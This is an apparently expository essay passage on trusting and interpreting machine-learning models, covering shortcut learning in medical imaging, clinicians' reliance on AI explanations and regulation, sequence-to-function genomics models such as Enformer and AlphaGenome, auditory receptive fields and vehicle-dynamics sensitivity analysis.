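*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and several researchers repaired this pneumonia model. They used GAM Changer, a tool for editing additive models, to review its graphs and set the effect of asthma to zero. They call this a conservative edit because asthmatics may well have a higher risk than average, and they want further experiments before adjusting the effect again. The data are not enough to estimate the right value because they include few asthmatics who went without intensive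 care.

The team also changed the model's predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been about the same as for people 30 years younger. The edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and added two false alarms among the 28 patients it affected. Measured accuracy is a poor guide to whether such edits are right, because the test data contain the same patterns of care as the training data. The editors therefore have to rely on their medical knowledge, which can also be wrong. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

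### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Medical images give a model many more ways to predict well for the wrong reason. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. A network trained on both systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

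The 0.931 was misleading even for the source hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Pooling the images raised the score because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

The networks could easily have used this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

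To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both sources | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network appeared to perform better at the source hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, but the pattern within the source hospitals is clear.

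The risk remains even when a model is built for a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner was correlated with the diagnosis.

Later work found similar losses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies and found that models performed worse at other hospitals in all six. Some losses were small, but in one study the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in large pretrained models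 can carry over to many of the tools built on them.

Models designed to be interpretable can still perform worse at new sites. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested an interpretable mammography model and several comparison models at outside sites. All of them did worse, with an average drop in AUROC of 0.12.

### What explanations do for clinicians

Even a good model helps patients only if clinicians use its advice well. An explanation might increase a clinician's stated trust, improve the accuracy of the diagnosis, or help the clinician reject wrong advice. Studies often measure only one or two of these outcomes. Two reviews from 2026 counted the results for each:

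| Outcome | Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* | Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust and similar attitudes | 10 studies: 4 higher, 3 lower, 3 no effect | 33 studies: 24 higher, 7 mixed, 1 no effect, 1 lower |
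| Accuracy of decisions | 13 studies: 5 better, 6 no effect, 2 worse | 34 studies: 23 better, 6 mixed, 4 no effect, 1 worse |
| Resistance to wrong advice | No overall count; in 3 studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong | 6 studies: 2 better, 1 mixed, 1 no effect, 2 worse |

The second review is more favourable on accuracy, partly because it credits explanations with some gains that came from the AI itself. In one of its positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The heat map accounts for only 0.8 points of the 6-point gain, and its contribution was not statistically significant.

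The reviews also cover different studies. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers, while the median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had 10. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 studies at low risk of bias. The more cautious counts by Jackson and colleagues are therefore the better guide to whether explanations improve accuracy.

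In one of the eight stronger studies, 45 physicians in an emergency department used an AI system with heat maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system for breast cancer. The extra detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic performance.

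Clinicians' self-reports are also a weak substitute for measuring what they do. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, their ratings of how well they understood an explanation often differed from their actual understanding. Self-reports are still the most common measure of trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

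### Experiments with wrong advice

The clearest test of whether trust is warranted is to give clinicians wrong advice and see whether they reject it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

accuracy with AI = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the share of right advice that the clinician accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that the clinician rejects. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians more trusting, raising a from 80% to 95% and lowering r from 70% to 40%. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, accuracy rises from 79% to 89.5%. If the same AI is right in only 60% of cases at another hospital, accuracy falls from 76% to 73%. The explanation has the same effect on clinicians in both hospitals, but it helps in one and does harm in the other. This may be one reason why the studies disagree, and it means that an accuracy gain with a good model does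 not show that an explanation is safe.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a deliberately biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and randomly assigned about half of them to see explanations with the AI's predictions. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%:

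| AI shown to clinicians | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Showing clinicians the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Few other studies test for this directly. Only six of the 51 reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues used an explicit measure. In one of the six, researchers deliberately chose cases where the AI was wrong, and clinicians followed it in 86% of them. Explanations therefore did not reliably protect clinicians from the AI's errors, although the figure does not show how often they would have followed it without an explanation. In another, explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

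Some results are better. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as they should. In the two studies that compared experts with non-experts, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two studies with positive safety results both used designs intended to keep users from accepting advice uncritically. One deliberately added friction to using the AI, and the other showed contrasting explanations, which its designers call "judicial". This suggests that an explanation is more likely to help when it gives the clinician a reason to doubt the advice, but two studies are not enough to establish it.

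Showing how certain the AI is may have the same weakness as explaining its predictions. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, showing certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty shown was high.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, only two took place in real clinical settings, one followed clinicians over time, and three used large language models. Researchers therefore know little about how clinicians' reliance on a chatbot changes over months of use.

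### Should explanations be a condition of use?

Many researchers argue that clinicians should not use a model unless its individual predictions can be explained. Ud Din and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that clinicians must be able to interpret predictions and check them against their medical knowledge. A doctor is responsible for the patient and often has information that the model lacks. If an explanation shows that a low risk score depends on the patient's asthma, the doctor can recognise the mistake and ignore the score.

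Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against this requirement in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what in those parts mattered, so the doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model relied on the same features a doctor would. Explanations can also misdescribe the model, and these errors are hard to detect. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend relying on thorough validation across different groups of patients, and using explanations mainly to help developers and auditors find faults.

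The experiments mostly support this criticism. Explanations often had no effect on accuracy and did not reliably help clinicians catch errors. Defenders can reply that researchers have mostly tested one kind of explanation. Of the 51 imaging studies, 37 used methods that score parts of the image, and Ud Din and colleagues report more promising results for explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts. That is a good reason to keep testing these other kinds of explanation, but not to require them now.

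Defenders have a stronger reply in the asthma case, because validation can miss this kind of error. If every hospital gives asthmatics intensive care, the pattern will hold at all of them and the model will pass external validation. Zech and colleagues give a similar example from imaging. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It may do well in many hospitals but miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet.

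An accurate model can look wrong after release because doctors act on its predictions. If it correctly identifies high-risk patients and doctors respond with treatment that saves most of them, the outcomes will make the model look too pessimistic. To monitor the model, the hospital therefore has to compare predictions with outcomes, record what treatment patients received, and ideally run a trial that compares care with and without the model.

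In the asthma case, the researchers found the error by reading the model's general rules before anyone used it on patients, so the case does not show that doctors need an explanation for each patient. Zech and colleagues found the hospital shortcut by testing the networks at other hospitals, and a readable design would not have replaced that test. The evidence supports requiring both checks before release, along with an experiment that measures how often clinicians reject the model's wrong advice. An explanation for each prediction should be included only if the experiment shows that it helps clinicians reject that advice.

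### What regulators require

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because their makers showed them to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

Under US law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

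For this last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, which data its developers used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also give relevant information about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA does not ask for attribution scores or any other particular explanation method. Much of what it asks for is validation evidence, so its idea of a reviewable basis draws on both sides of the debate.

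The FDA does not consider the criterion met when a decision is urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar information can avoid regulation as a device, but software that predicts it for the next 24 hours cannot.

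Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model would meet the first criterion because it uses findings that someone has already read from the X-ray, which count as medical information. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks analyse the X-ray itself, so they would fail the criterion and be devices no matter how well their predictions could be explained. The guidance is not binding, and software that fails a criterion is still allowed but is subject to the FDA's rules for devices.

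On January 7, 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for software that is a device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers the whole life of a device, including validation, transparency, bias and monitoring performance after release. The draft was still not final in early October 2026, when the FDA listed it among its priorities for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers can already agree with the FDA on a plan for certain future changes to a device, then make those changes without a new application. How to monitor devices in use is less settled, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers for this monitoring.

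The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Strong and colleagues summarise it, the people responsible must be able to monitor such a system effectively and intervene to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act as originally adopted includes medical devices among these products.

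## What trust requires in biology

Biologists often hope to find the kind of context-dependence that makes a medical model hard to trust. A mutation that is harmless in one person can harm another because the rest of their DNA differs. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues also note that some genes may matter more in one subpopulation than in another. Researchers can use a model that captures such differences to decide what to investigate. But a model can also get them wrong, so biologists need evidence that an effect exists in cells as well as in the model.

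### Epistasis and the choice of scale

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome. Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *BEND 2.0*, a set of tests for models of DNA, measure it like any other interaction:

interaction = combined effect − effect of mutation A − effect of mutation B

All three effects are changes from the same original sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stretch of DNA keeps a gene at an activity of 100 and that each mutation halves it:

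| Sequence | Activity | Logarithm of activity (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 6.64 |
| Mutation A | 50 | 5.64 |
| Mutation B | 50 | 5.64 |
| Both mutations | 25 | 4.64 |
| Interaction | +25 | 0 |

On the activity scale, each mutation alone removes 50, so together they should remove 100, but they remove only 75. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each mutation subtracts 1 and both subtract 2, so the epistasis disappears. Taking logarithms can also create epistasis. If each mutation alone left an activity of 55 and both together left 10, the effects would add up exactly on the activity scale, but the logarithms would show an interaction of −1.6.

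Whether to measure activity on a logarithmic or a plain scale depends on how the effects combine. A logarithmic scale suits mutations that each multiply activity by some factor, and a plain scale suits DNA elements that each add their own amount. A laboratory measurement may also level off near its maximum, which makes combined effects look smaller than they are. A reversal is more robust, because a mutation that raises activity on one genetic background and lowers it on another does so on every scale that keeps the activities in the same order.

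### Mutating DNA inside a model

A sequence-to-function model reads a stretch of DNA and predicts what laboratory instruments would measure there. One common target is gene expression, the amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene. Enformer, a model from 2021, reads about 197,000 DNA letters at a time. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that reads a million.

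Virtual mutation applies the finite-change measurement to such a model:

1. Run the model on the original sequence and record the predicted activity of one gene in one cell type.
2. Replace one letter with one of the three alternatives and run the model again.
3. Record the change.
4. Repeat for every alternative at every position of interest.
5. To look for interactions, change two letters together and subtract their separate effects.

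The usual score for gene expression is a difference of logarithms. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* gives it as

score = log(predicted expression with the new letter + 0.001) − log(predicted expression with the original letter + 0.001)

where the 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. An analyst who uses this score to look for epistasis has therefore already chosen a scale.

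A stretch of 200 DNA letters has 600 possible single changes and 179,100 possible pairs of changes. A million letters have 3 million single changes and about 4.5 trillion pairs. AlphaGenome takes less than a second per variant, but at one second each, testing all 4.5 trillion pairs would take more than 100,000 years on one processor, so analysts have to choose which pairs to test. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) presents a database of the predicted effects of every possible single-letter change in the human genome, about 9 billion in total. The database lists changes one at a time, so it contains no interactions.

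The letters with large scores often form motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. But a motif with small scores can still matter. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and one is enough, changing a letter in only one copy has no effect. Only changing both copies reveals that the gene depends on the motif.

A case from leukaemia shows how much the starting sequence matters. In some patients, a small insertion about 7,500 letters from the gene TAL1 switches the gene on. Avsec and colleagues ran virtual mutations on the normal sequence and found that no letter within 40 positions of the insertion site affected predicted TAL1 expression. When they started from the sequence with the insertion, predicted expression depended on a new binding motif for the protein MYB, which earlier laboratory work had identified. It also depended on a nearby ETS-like motif, which is present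 in the normal sequence but has no predicted effect there. Nobody yet knows what the ETS-like motif does, so its apparent dependence on the insertion is a new hypothesis about epistasis.

### Surrogate models and random backgrounds

Thousands of single-letter scores are hard to read. An analyst can instead fit a surrogate, a simple equation that imitates the network around one sequence. This involves making, say, 10,000 copies of the sequence, changing a random tenth of the letters in each, running the network on all of them and fitting

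prediction ≈ g(b₀ + a term for each changed letter + a term for each chosen pair of changes)

The analyst fits the curve g together with the terms to account for scale. If the network's output simply levels off at high activity, g bends and the pair terms can stay near zero. Without g, the levelling off would look like interactions between many pairs. Since 10,000 runs cannot determine 179,100 pair terms, the analyst has to restrict them, for instance to pairs of nearby letters.

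Testing the surrogate on new mutated copies of the original sequence measures how well it imitates the network, but not whether the network's predictions are correct for cells. The surrogate may also fail on sequences that differ more from the original.

*SeqMaestro* (2026) fits a readable model across many sequences instead of around one. In one application, the readable model approximates AlphaGenome's predictions of a signal related to gene activity in neural tissue. It used only the central 256 letters, while AlphaGenome used 16,384, but still achieved much of the predictive performance of a more flexible model. It linked the predicted signal to possible binding sites for two protein families, MEIS and RFX, and laboratories could now test those links.

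To find out what a motif does apart from its usual neighbours, an analyst can insert it into many random sequences and average the change:

motif effect = average of [f(random sequence with the motif) − f(same sequence without it)]

Inserting two motifs separately and together, at various distances, shows whether they interact. If motif A adds 0.2, motif B adds 0.3 and both together add 1.1, the interaction at that distance is 0.6.

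This average has the same weaknesses as partial dependence. Random DNA is unlike the real genomes the model was trained on, and opposite effects on different backgrounds cancel. The ETS-like motif near TAL1 might show no effect in this test, because random sequences will rarely have a MYB site beside it.

### Accurate across genes, wrong across people

In 2023, two groups tested whether sequence-to-function models could predict differences in gene expression between people from their DNA. Sasse, Ng and colleagues used the genomes of 839 people and measurements of gene expression in their brain tissue (*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*).

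Enformer did well at predicting which genes are more active than others on average. Across 13,397 genes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the measurements. Sasse and colleagues then tested, one gene at a time, whether the model could predict which people had higher expression of that gene. Over 6,825 genes, the average correlation was 0.01. The predictions were significantly related to the measurements for 598 genes, but for 195 of these, about a third, the relationship was negative, meaning the model predicted higher expression for people who had lower expression.

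A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two people have expression levels of 1.9 and 2.1 for one gene and 9.9 and 10.1 for another, and a model's predictions swap the two people's values for each gene. The correlation between predictions and measurements is 0.999 over all four values but −1 within each gene. Because expression differs much more between genes than between people, the overall correlation barely depends on whether the model predicts the differences between people correctly.

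Sasse and colleagues used virtual mutation to find the source of the errors. In 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants usually accounted for the predicted differences between people. In the genes with wrong predictions, nearly all these variants had predicted effects in the opposite direction from the measured associations. Adding up the separate variant effects approximated Enformer's predictions reasonably well for 95% of the genes examined, so the main problem was the direction of individual effects rather than interactions between variants.

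Enformer was sometimes right about both the differences between people and their cause. For the gene DDX11, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured expression across people, and it relied on the same single variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as the cause.

In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) tested four models on 421 people and 3,259 genes. For all four, the average correlation between predicted and measured expression across people was near zero. The models agreed more on the strength of a gene's correlation than on whether it was positive or negative, and averaging their predictions helped only slightly. This disagreement about sign is a form of model multiplicity that matters to biologists, because the direction of an effect is often the first thing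 they want to know.

Simple linear models, trained separately for each gene with people's genetic variants as inputs, did better in both studies. Sasse and colleagues compared them with Enformer on 1,570 genes. The linear models had an average correlation of 0.26, against 0.02 for Enformer, and made no significant predictions in the wrong direction. The comparison is uneven because the linear models were trained on differences between people and Enformer was not, but it shows that the DNA contained information that Enformer did not use.

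### What AlphaGenome changed

AlphaGenome is clearly better at predicting the direction of an effect. Avsec and colleagues tested it on variants associated with gene expression across people that statistical analysis had identified as likely causes. They did not test it on whole personal genomes, which they call a known weakness of such models. Shen (2025) had already done so for 300 genes in many tissues in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*.

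| Test | Earlier model | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a variant's effect (AUROC, where chance is 0.5) | 0.75 (Borzoi) | 0.80 |
| Size of a variant's effect (rank correlation) | 0.39 (Borzoi) | 0.49 |
| Variants recovered when 90% of the predicted directions are correct | 19% (Borzoi) | 41% |
| Gene–tissue pairs with a positive correlation across people | 45% (Enformer) | 72% |

The last row comes from Shen's counts of 2,459 positive and 971 negative correlations for AlphaGenome, compared with 1,557 and 1,873 for Enformer. For one gene, CUTALP, the correlation in lung tissue went from −0.81 with Enformer to +0.82 with AlphaGenome. These counts include weak correlations that could be due to chance, and more than a quarter of AlphaGenome's are still negative. AlphaGenome also still performed worse than models trained on data from individual people.

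One remedy is to train the networks on individual people's genomes too. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, point out that training on a single reference genome never includes two versions of the same stretch of DNA. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, trained a small network on several hundred personal genomes. For the genes it had trained on, the network predicted new people's expression as well as the linear models did. It also got the direction right for GSTM3, which Enformer had predicted in the wrong direction. Virtual mutation revealed a plausible reason: the variant disrupts a motif that lowers expression.

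The network did not predict differences between people for genes outside its training set. Li, Luo and Huang (2026) found the same in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*. After training on 50 people, their best model reached an average correlation of 0.194 for genes in its training set. For new genes, the correlation stayed close to zero even after training on 250 people. AlphaGenome was the best of the models trained only on the reference genome, but its correlations were modest.

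Networks trained on people's genomes seem to learn which variants go with higher expression of particular genes, but not general rules about DNA, as Spiro and colleagues conclude about their own network. They had more success with DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, where training on 100,000 regions also improved predictions for new regions.

Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* that the models' scores across genes come largely from telling genes that are switched on from genes that are switched off. The models are worse at predicting changes in the expression level of active genes, and these changes matter more for disease. Zhang and colleagues also found inconsistencies between published code and reported performance.

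### Cell types and interactions

The type of cell is part of the context too. AlphaGenome 2, released on November 11, 2026, takes the cell type or state as an input alongside the DNA. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that this input changes how the network processes the sequence from the earliest layers. *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, reports that at a threshold where 90% of the model's picks were correct, it found 30% of the causal variants that affect expression in particular immune cells and missed the other 70%. The first AlphaGenome, after extra training on single-cell data, found 16%.

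Interactions between mutations remain much harder to predict than their combined effects. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested models on laboratory measurements of single and double mutations in 110 genes. The predictions of one model, NTv3, had these average correlations with the measured effects on splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins RNA:

| What the model predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|
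| Effect of a single mutation | 0.409 |
| Combined effect of two mutations | 0.500 |
| Interaction between the two | 0.046 |

Replacing NTv3's predictions for double mutations with the sum of its predictions for the two single mutations lowered the correlation only from 0.500 to 0.493. Nearly all of the model's success therefore came from adding single effects, but a researcher who saw only the 0.500 could reasonably assume that it had learned how mutations interact.

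Part of the problem is measurement noise. A single effect is the difference between two measurements, but an interaction combines four, so it has twice the noise variance, and it is often smaller. Repeated measurements of these interactions correlated at only 0.171.

In another dataset, laboratories had measured the effects of 68,026 mutations, each on two backgrounds that differed by one DNA letter. AlphaGenome's predictions of how the effect changed between backgrounds had a correlation of 0.260 with the measurements, better than Enformer's 0.181. Predictions were best when the mutation was within ten positions of the letter that differed. So AlphaGenome has learned something about epistasis, but a single predicted interaction is weak evidence that the interaction exists.

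### A receptive field that changes with the sound

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they describe what a part of the brain responds to. The receptive field of a site in the auditory cortex is a map of which pitches, at which delays, raise or lower the site's activity. The traditional model is linear, with one weight for each pitch and delay, so the map is the same for every sound.

Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses with deep neural network models*, replaced it with a neural network. They trained the network on recordings from electrodes in the brains of neurosurgical patients who were listening to speech. Its units are either on or off, like those in the small network for dose and type. As long as the same units stay on, the network is exactly linear:

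predicted response = w₁(s)s₁ + … + wₙ(s)sₙ + b(s)

The numbers s₁ to sₙ describe the recent sound, and the weights w(s) form the receptive field at that moment. A small enough change in the sound does not switch any unit on or off, so these weights equal the slopes, unlike the context weights in contextual regression.

The network predicted the recorded responses better than the linear model did, particularly outside the primary auditory cortex. Its receptive fields changed with the speech in three ways. They became stronger or weaker, they kept responding to a feature of the sound for a while after it had passed, and they changed shape to respond to different features. The balance among these changes differed between primary and nonprimary areas.

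Keshishian and colleagues tested the network's predictions on speech that they had not used for training. They also retrained the network on different portions of the recordings and kept only the parts of the receptive fields that were consistent. This consistency makes it unlikely that the fields are accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence about how the brain produces the responses, because different mechanisms could produce the same responses to speech. A stricter test would use the receptive fields to design new sounds, predict how a site will respond to them and then play them.

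### From a model's effect to a biological finding

Retraining the model is an easy first check, since an effect that changes direction with the random seed is not worth testing in the laboratory. But models can agree and still be wrong. For the gene SNHG5, predictions from three of the four models that Huang and colleagues tested strongly contradicted the measured differences between people, and only the fourth got the direction right.

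Models with similar accuracy can also attribute an effect to different causes. Shen compared AlphaGenome with a random forest on the gene ABI3. Their predictions were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.46, and both gave the most weight to the same mutation. But the random forest also relied on a mutation that barely affected AlphaGenome's predictions, and AlphaGenome gave moderate weight to two that the random forest ignored.

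The next step is to compare the predicted effects with experiments that change the DNA. Comparing DNA and expression across people is a poor substitute, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. A variant with no effect on expression can still be correlated with it because it sits next to a variant that affects it, much as type was correlated with the sign of dose in the changed example.

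In a reporter assay, researchers attach a short piece of DNA to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, then compare versions with different letters. They can test thousands of changes at once, but Gayoso and colleagues point out that the DNA is outside its natural surroundings. A mutation that has an effect in the assay may therefore have none in its normal position. Gene editing changes the DNA in place but works only for a limited number of sites and cell types, so the two kinds of experiment complement each other.

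AlphaGenome has passed some tests of both kinds. Its predictions of how open the DNA is correlated at 0.57 with the effects measured in one set of reporter assays, although it was not trained on those assays. Another test used experiments in which researchers silenced stretches of DNA in living cells to see which genes those stretches control. AlphaGenome linked stretches to genes about as well as a model trained for that task, although it underestimated the influence of stretches very far from the gene.

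The test data must differ meaningfully from the training data. Two mutated versions of one sequence are nearly identical, so putting one in the training data and the other in the test data makes the test too easy. Bjerregaard and colleagues keep related sequences together when they divide the data. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* likewise scored each sequence with a model that had not been trained on it.

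A prediction is most informative when it could easily have been wrong. "This mutation affects TAL1" is a weak prediction, because a change in either direction would confirm it. Avsec and colleagues ran a stronger test by comparing the cancer-causing insertions with random insertions of the same length. The model predicted larger increases in TAL1 for the cancer-causing ones. Researchers already knew that these insertions switch TAL1 on, so the comparison tested the model but revealed nothing new about the gene.

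A laboratory could test the predicted role of the ETS-like motif by preparing four kinds of cells, with and without the insertion, and with the motif intact or destroyed in each case. According to the model, destroying the motif should change TAL1 expression only in cells with the insertion. If expression changes equally in cells with and without the insertion, or in neither, the predicted epistasis is wrong. Until someone does this experiment, the motif remains a good candidate for testing, like the unusual pattern of histone marks in the open-chromatin study.

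### Is prediction enough?

Some scientists are content with a model that predicts well, even if no one understands it. This is a strong position when the goal is to choose experiments. Bjerregaard and colleagues had models search nearly 600 candidates for a mutation with the same effect as a known one. AlphaGenome's first choice ranked, on average, at the 24th percentile, where lower is better and a random choice would average 50. A laboratory with money for ten experiments can benefit from such predictions even if the model's reasons are wrong, because the experiments will expose the mistakes.

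A claim that a model "predicts well" always refers to particular cases. Enformer predicted well across genes but failed across people. The linear models predict well across people, but they cannot estimate the effect of a variant absent from their training data, and they may attribute an effect to a harmless variant that people inherit along with the real cause. A model that does this can fail when the pattern of inheritance changes. Li and colleagues trained their network on people of European ancestry and found that the benefit shrank in people from Ibadan, Nigeria. Genes with larger losses tended to have more unfamiliar variants and different patterns of joint inheritance, although neither fully explained the losses.

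The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. The genomic results support this. Enformer is opaque, but its account of DDX11 deserves some confidence because independent evidence points to the same variant. A surrogate of AlphaGenome inherits all of AlphaGenome's errors, even if its equation is easy to read.

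As a defender of prediction could point out, testing this link largely means making more predictions, including predictions about edited DNA. This removes much of the disagreement, since a model that correctly predicted the results of new interventions in new genes and new populations would have passed nearly every test that Sullivan's view requires. No current model of gene expression is close to that. Even with such a model, understanding would add something, because a biologist who knows that a variant disrupts a particular protein's binding site can work out, without running the model, what should happen in a cell that lacks the protein.

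## What trust requires in autonomous driving

The grounds for trusting a self-driving car have to exist before the drive, because a passenger has no time to check its decisions on the road. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres in the three seconds a passenger might take to read an explanation, and by then it is too late to act on it. By contrast, a biologist can test a prediction in the laboratory before relying on it, and a doctor can usually take a minute to question a model's advice.

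The inputs are also harder to interpret. Even a small steering network from 2017, described below, takes in 38,400 numbers per picture (80 by 160 pixels in three colour channels). A single pixel rarely has an effect worth reporting, so analysts have to change whole objects or regions. The car's actions also change its later inputs. If the car drifts left, the next pictures show the road from further left, whereas an X-ray doesn't depend on what a model predicted for the previous patient. Small errors can therefore carry the car into situations missing from its training data.

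### The operational design domain

Engineers deal with part of this problem by limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are called its operational design domain. For example, a manufacturer might design a system only for motorways in dry weather. Approval and safety claims then cover only that domain. The car must also detect when it is leaving the domain, for instance when rain turns to snow, and respond safely.

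A component that works in one part of the domain may fail in another. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (Schubert, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) tests this for physical equations that predict how a car will move. A controller uses these predictions to choose the steering and speed. If the car is full of passengers and the equations don't include their mass, the predictions will be inaccurate.

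The model has 10 state variables, such as forward speed, and 49 parameters, such as mass. Schubert and colleagues calculated the slope of the states with respect to the parameters throughout a manoeuvre and put the slopes on a common scale:

normalised sensitivity = (parameter value / largest expected value of the state) × ∂state/∂parameter

A value of 0.5 means that a 10% error in the parameter shifts the state by about 5% of its largest expected value. The full model has 490 such curves. Schubert and colleagues added up the absolute values of 12 of them, for three states (forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning) and four parameters (mass, resistance to turning, the position of the centre of gravity and tyre friction). They then simulated lane changes on a straight road:

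| Condition varied | Conditions held fixed | Total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration limit | 50 km/h, friction 1 | Rises with the limit and follows the sideways acceleration |
| Speed | Acceleration limit 3 m/s², friction 1 | Rises with speed |
| Friction | Acceleration limit 3 m/s², 50 km/h | Almost constant at high friction, but far higher at 0.4 and below |

Accelerating or braking in a straight line had a negligible effect. Because the results are sums, they show when parameter errors matter but not which of the four parameters is responsible.

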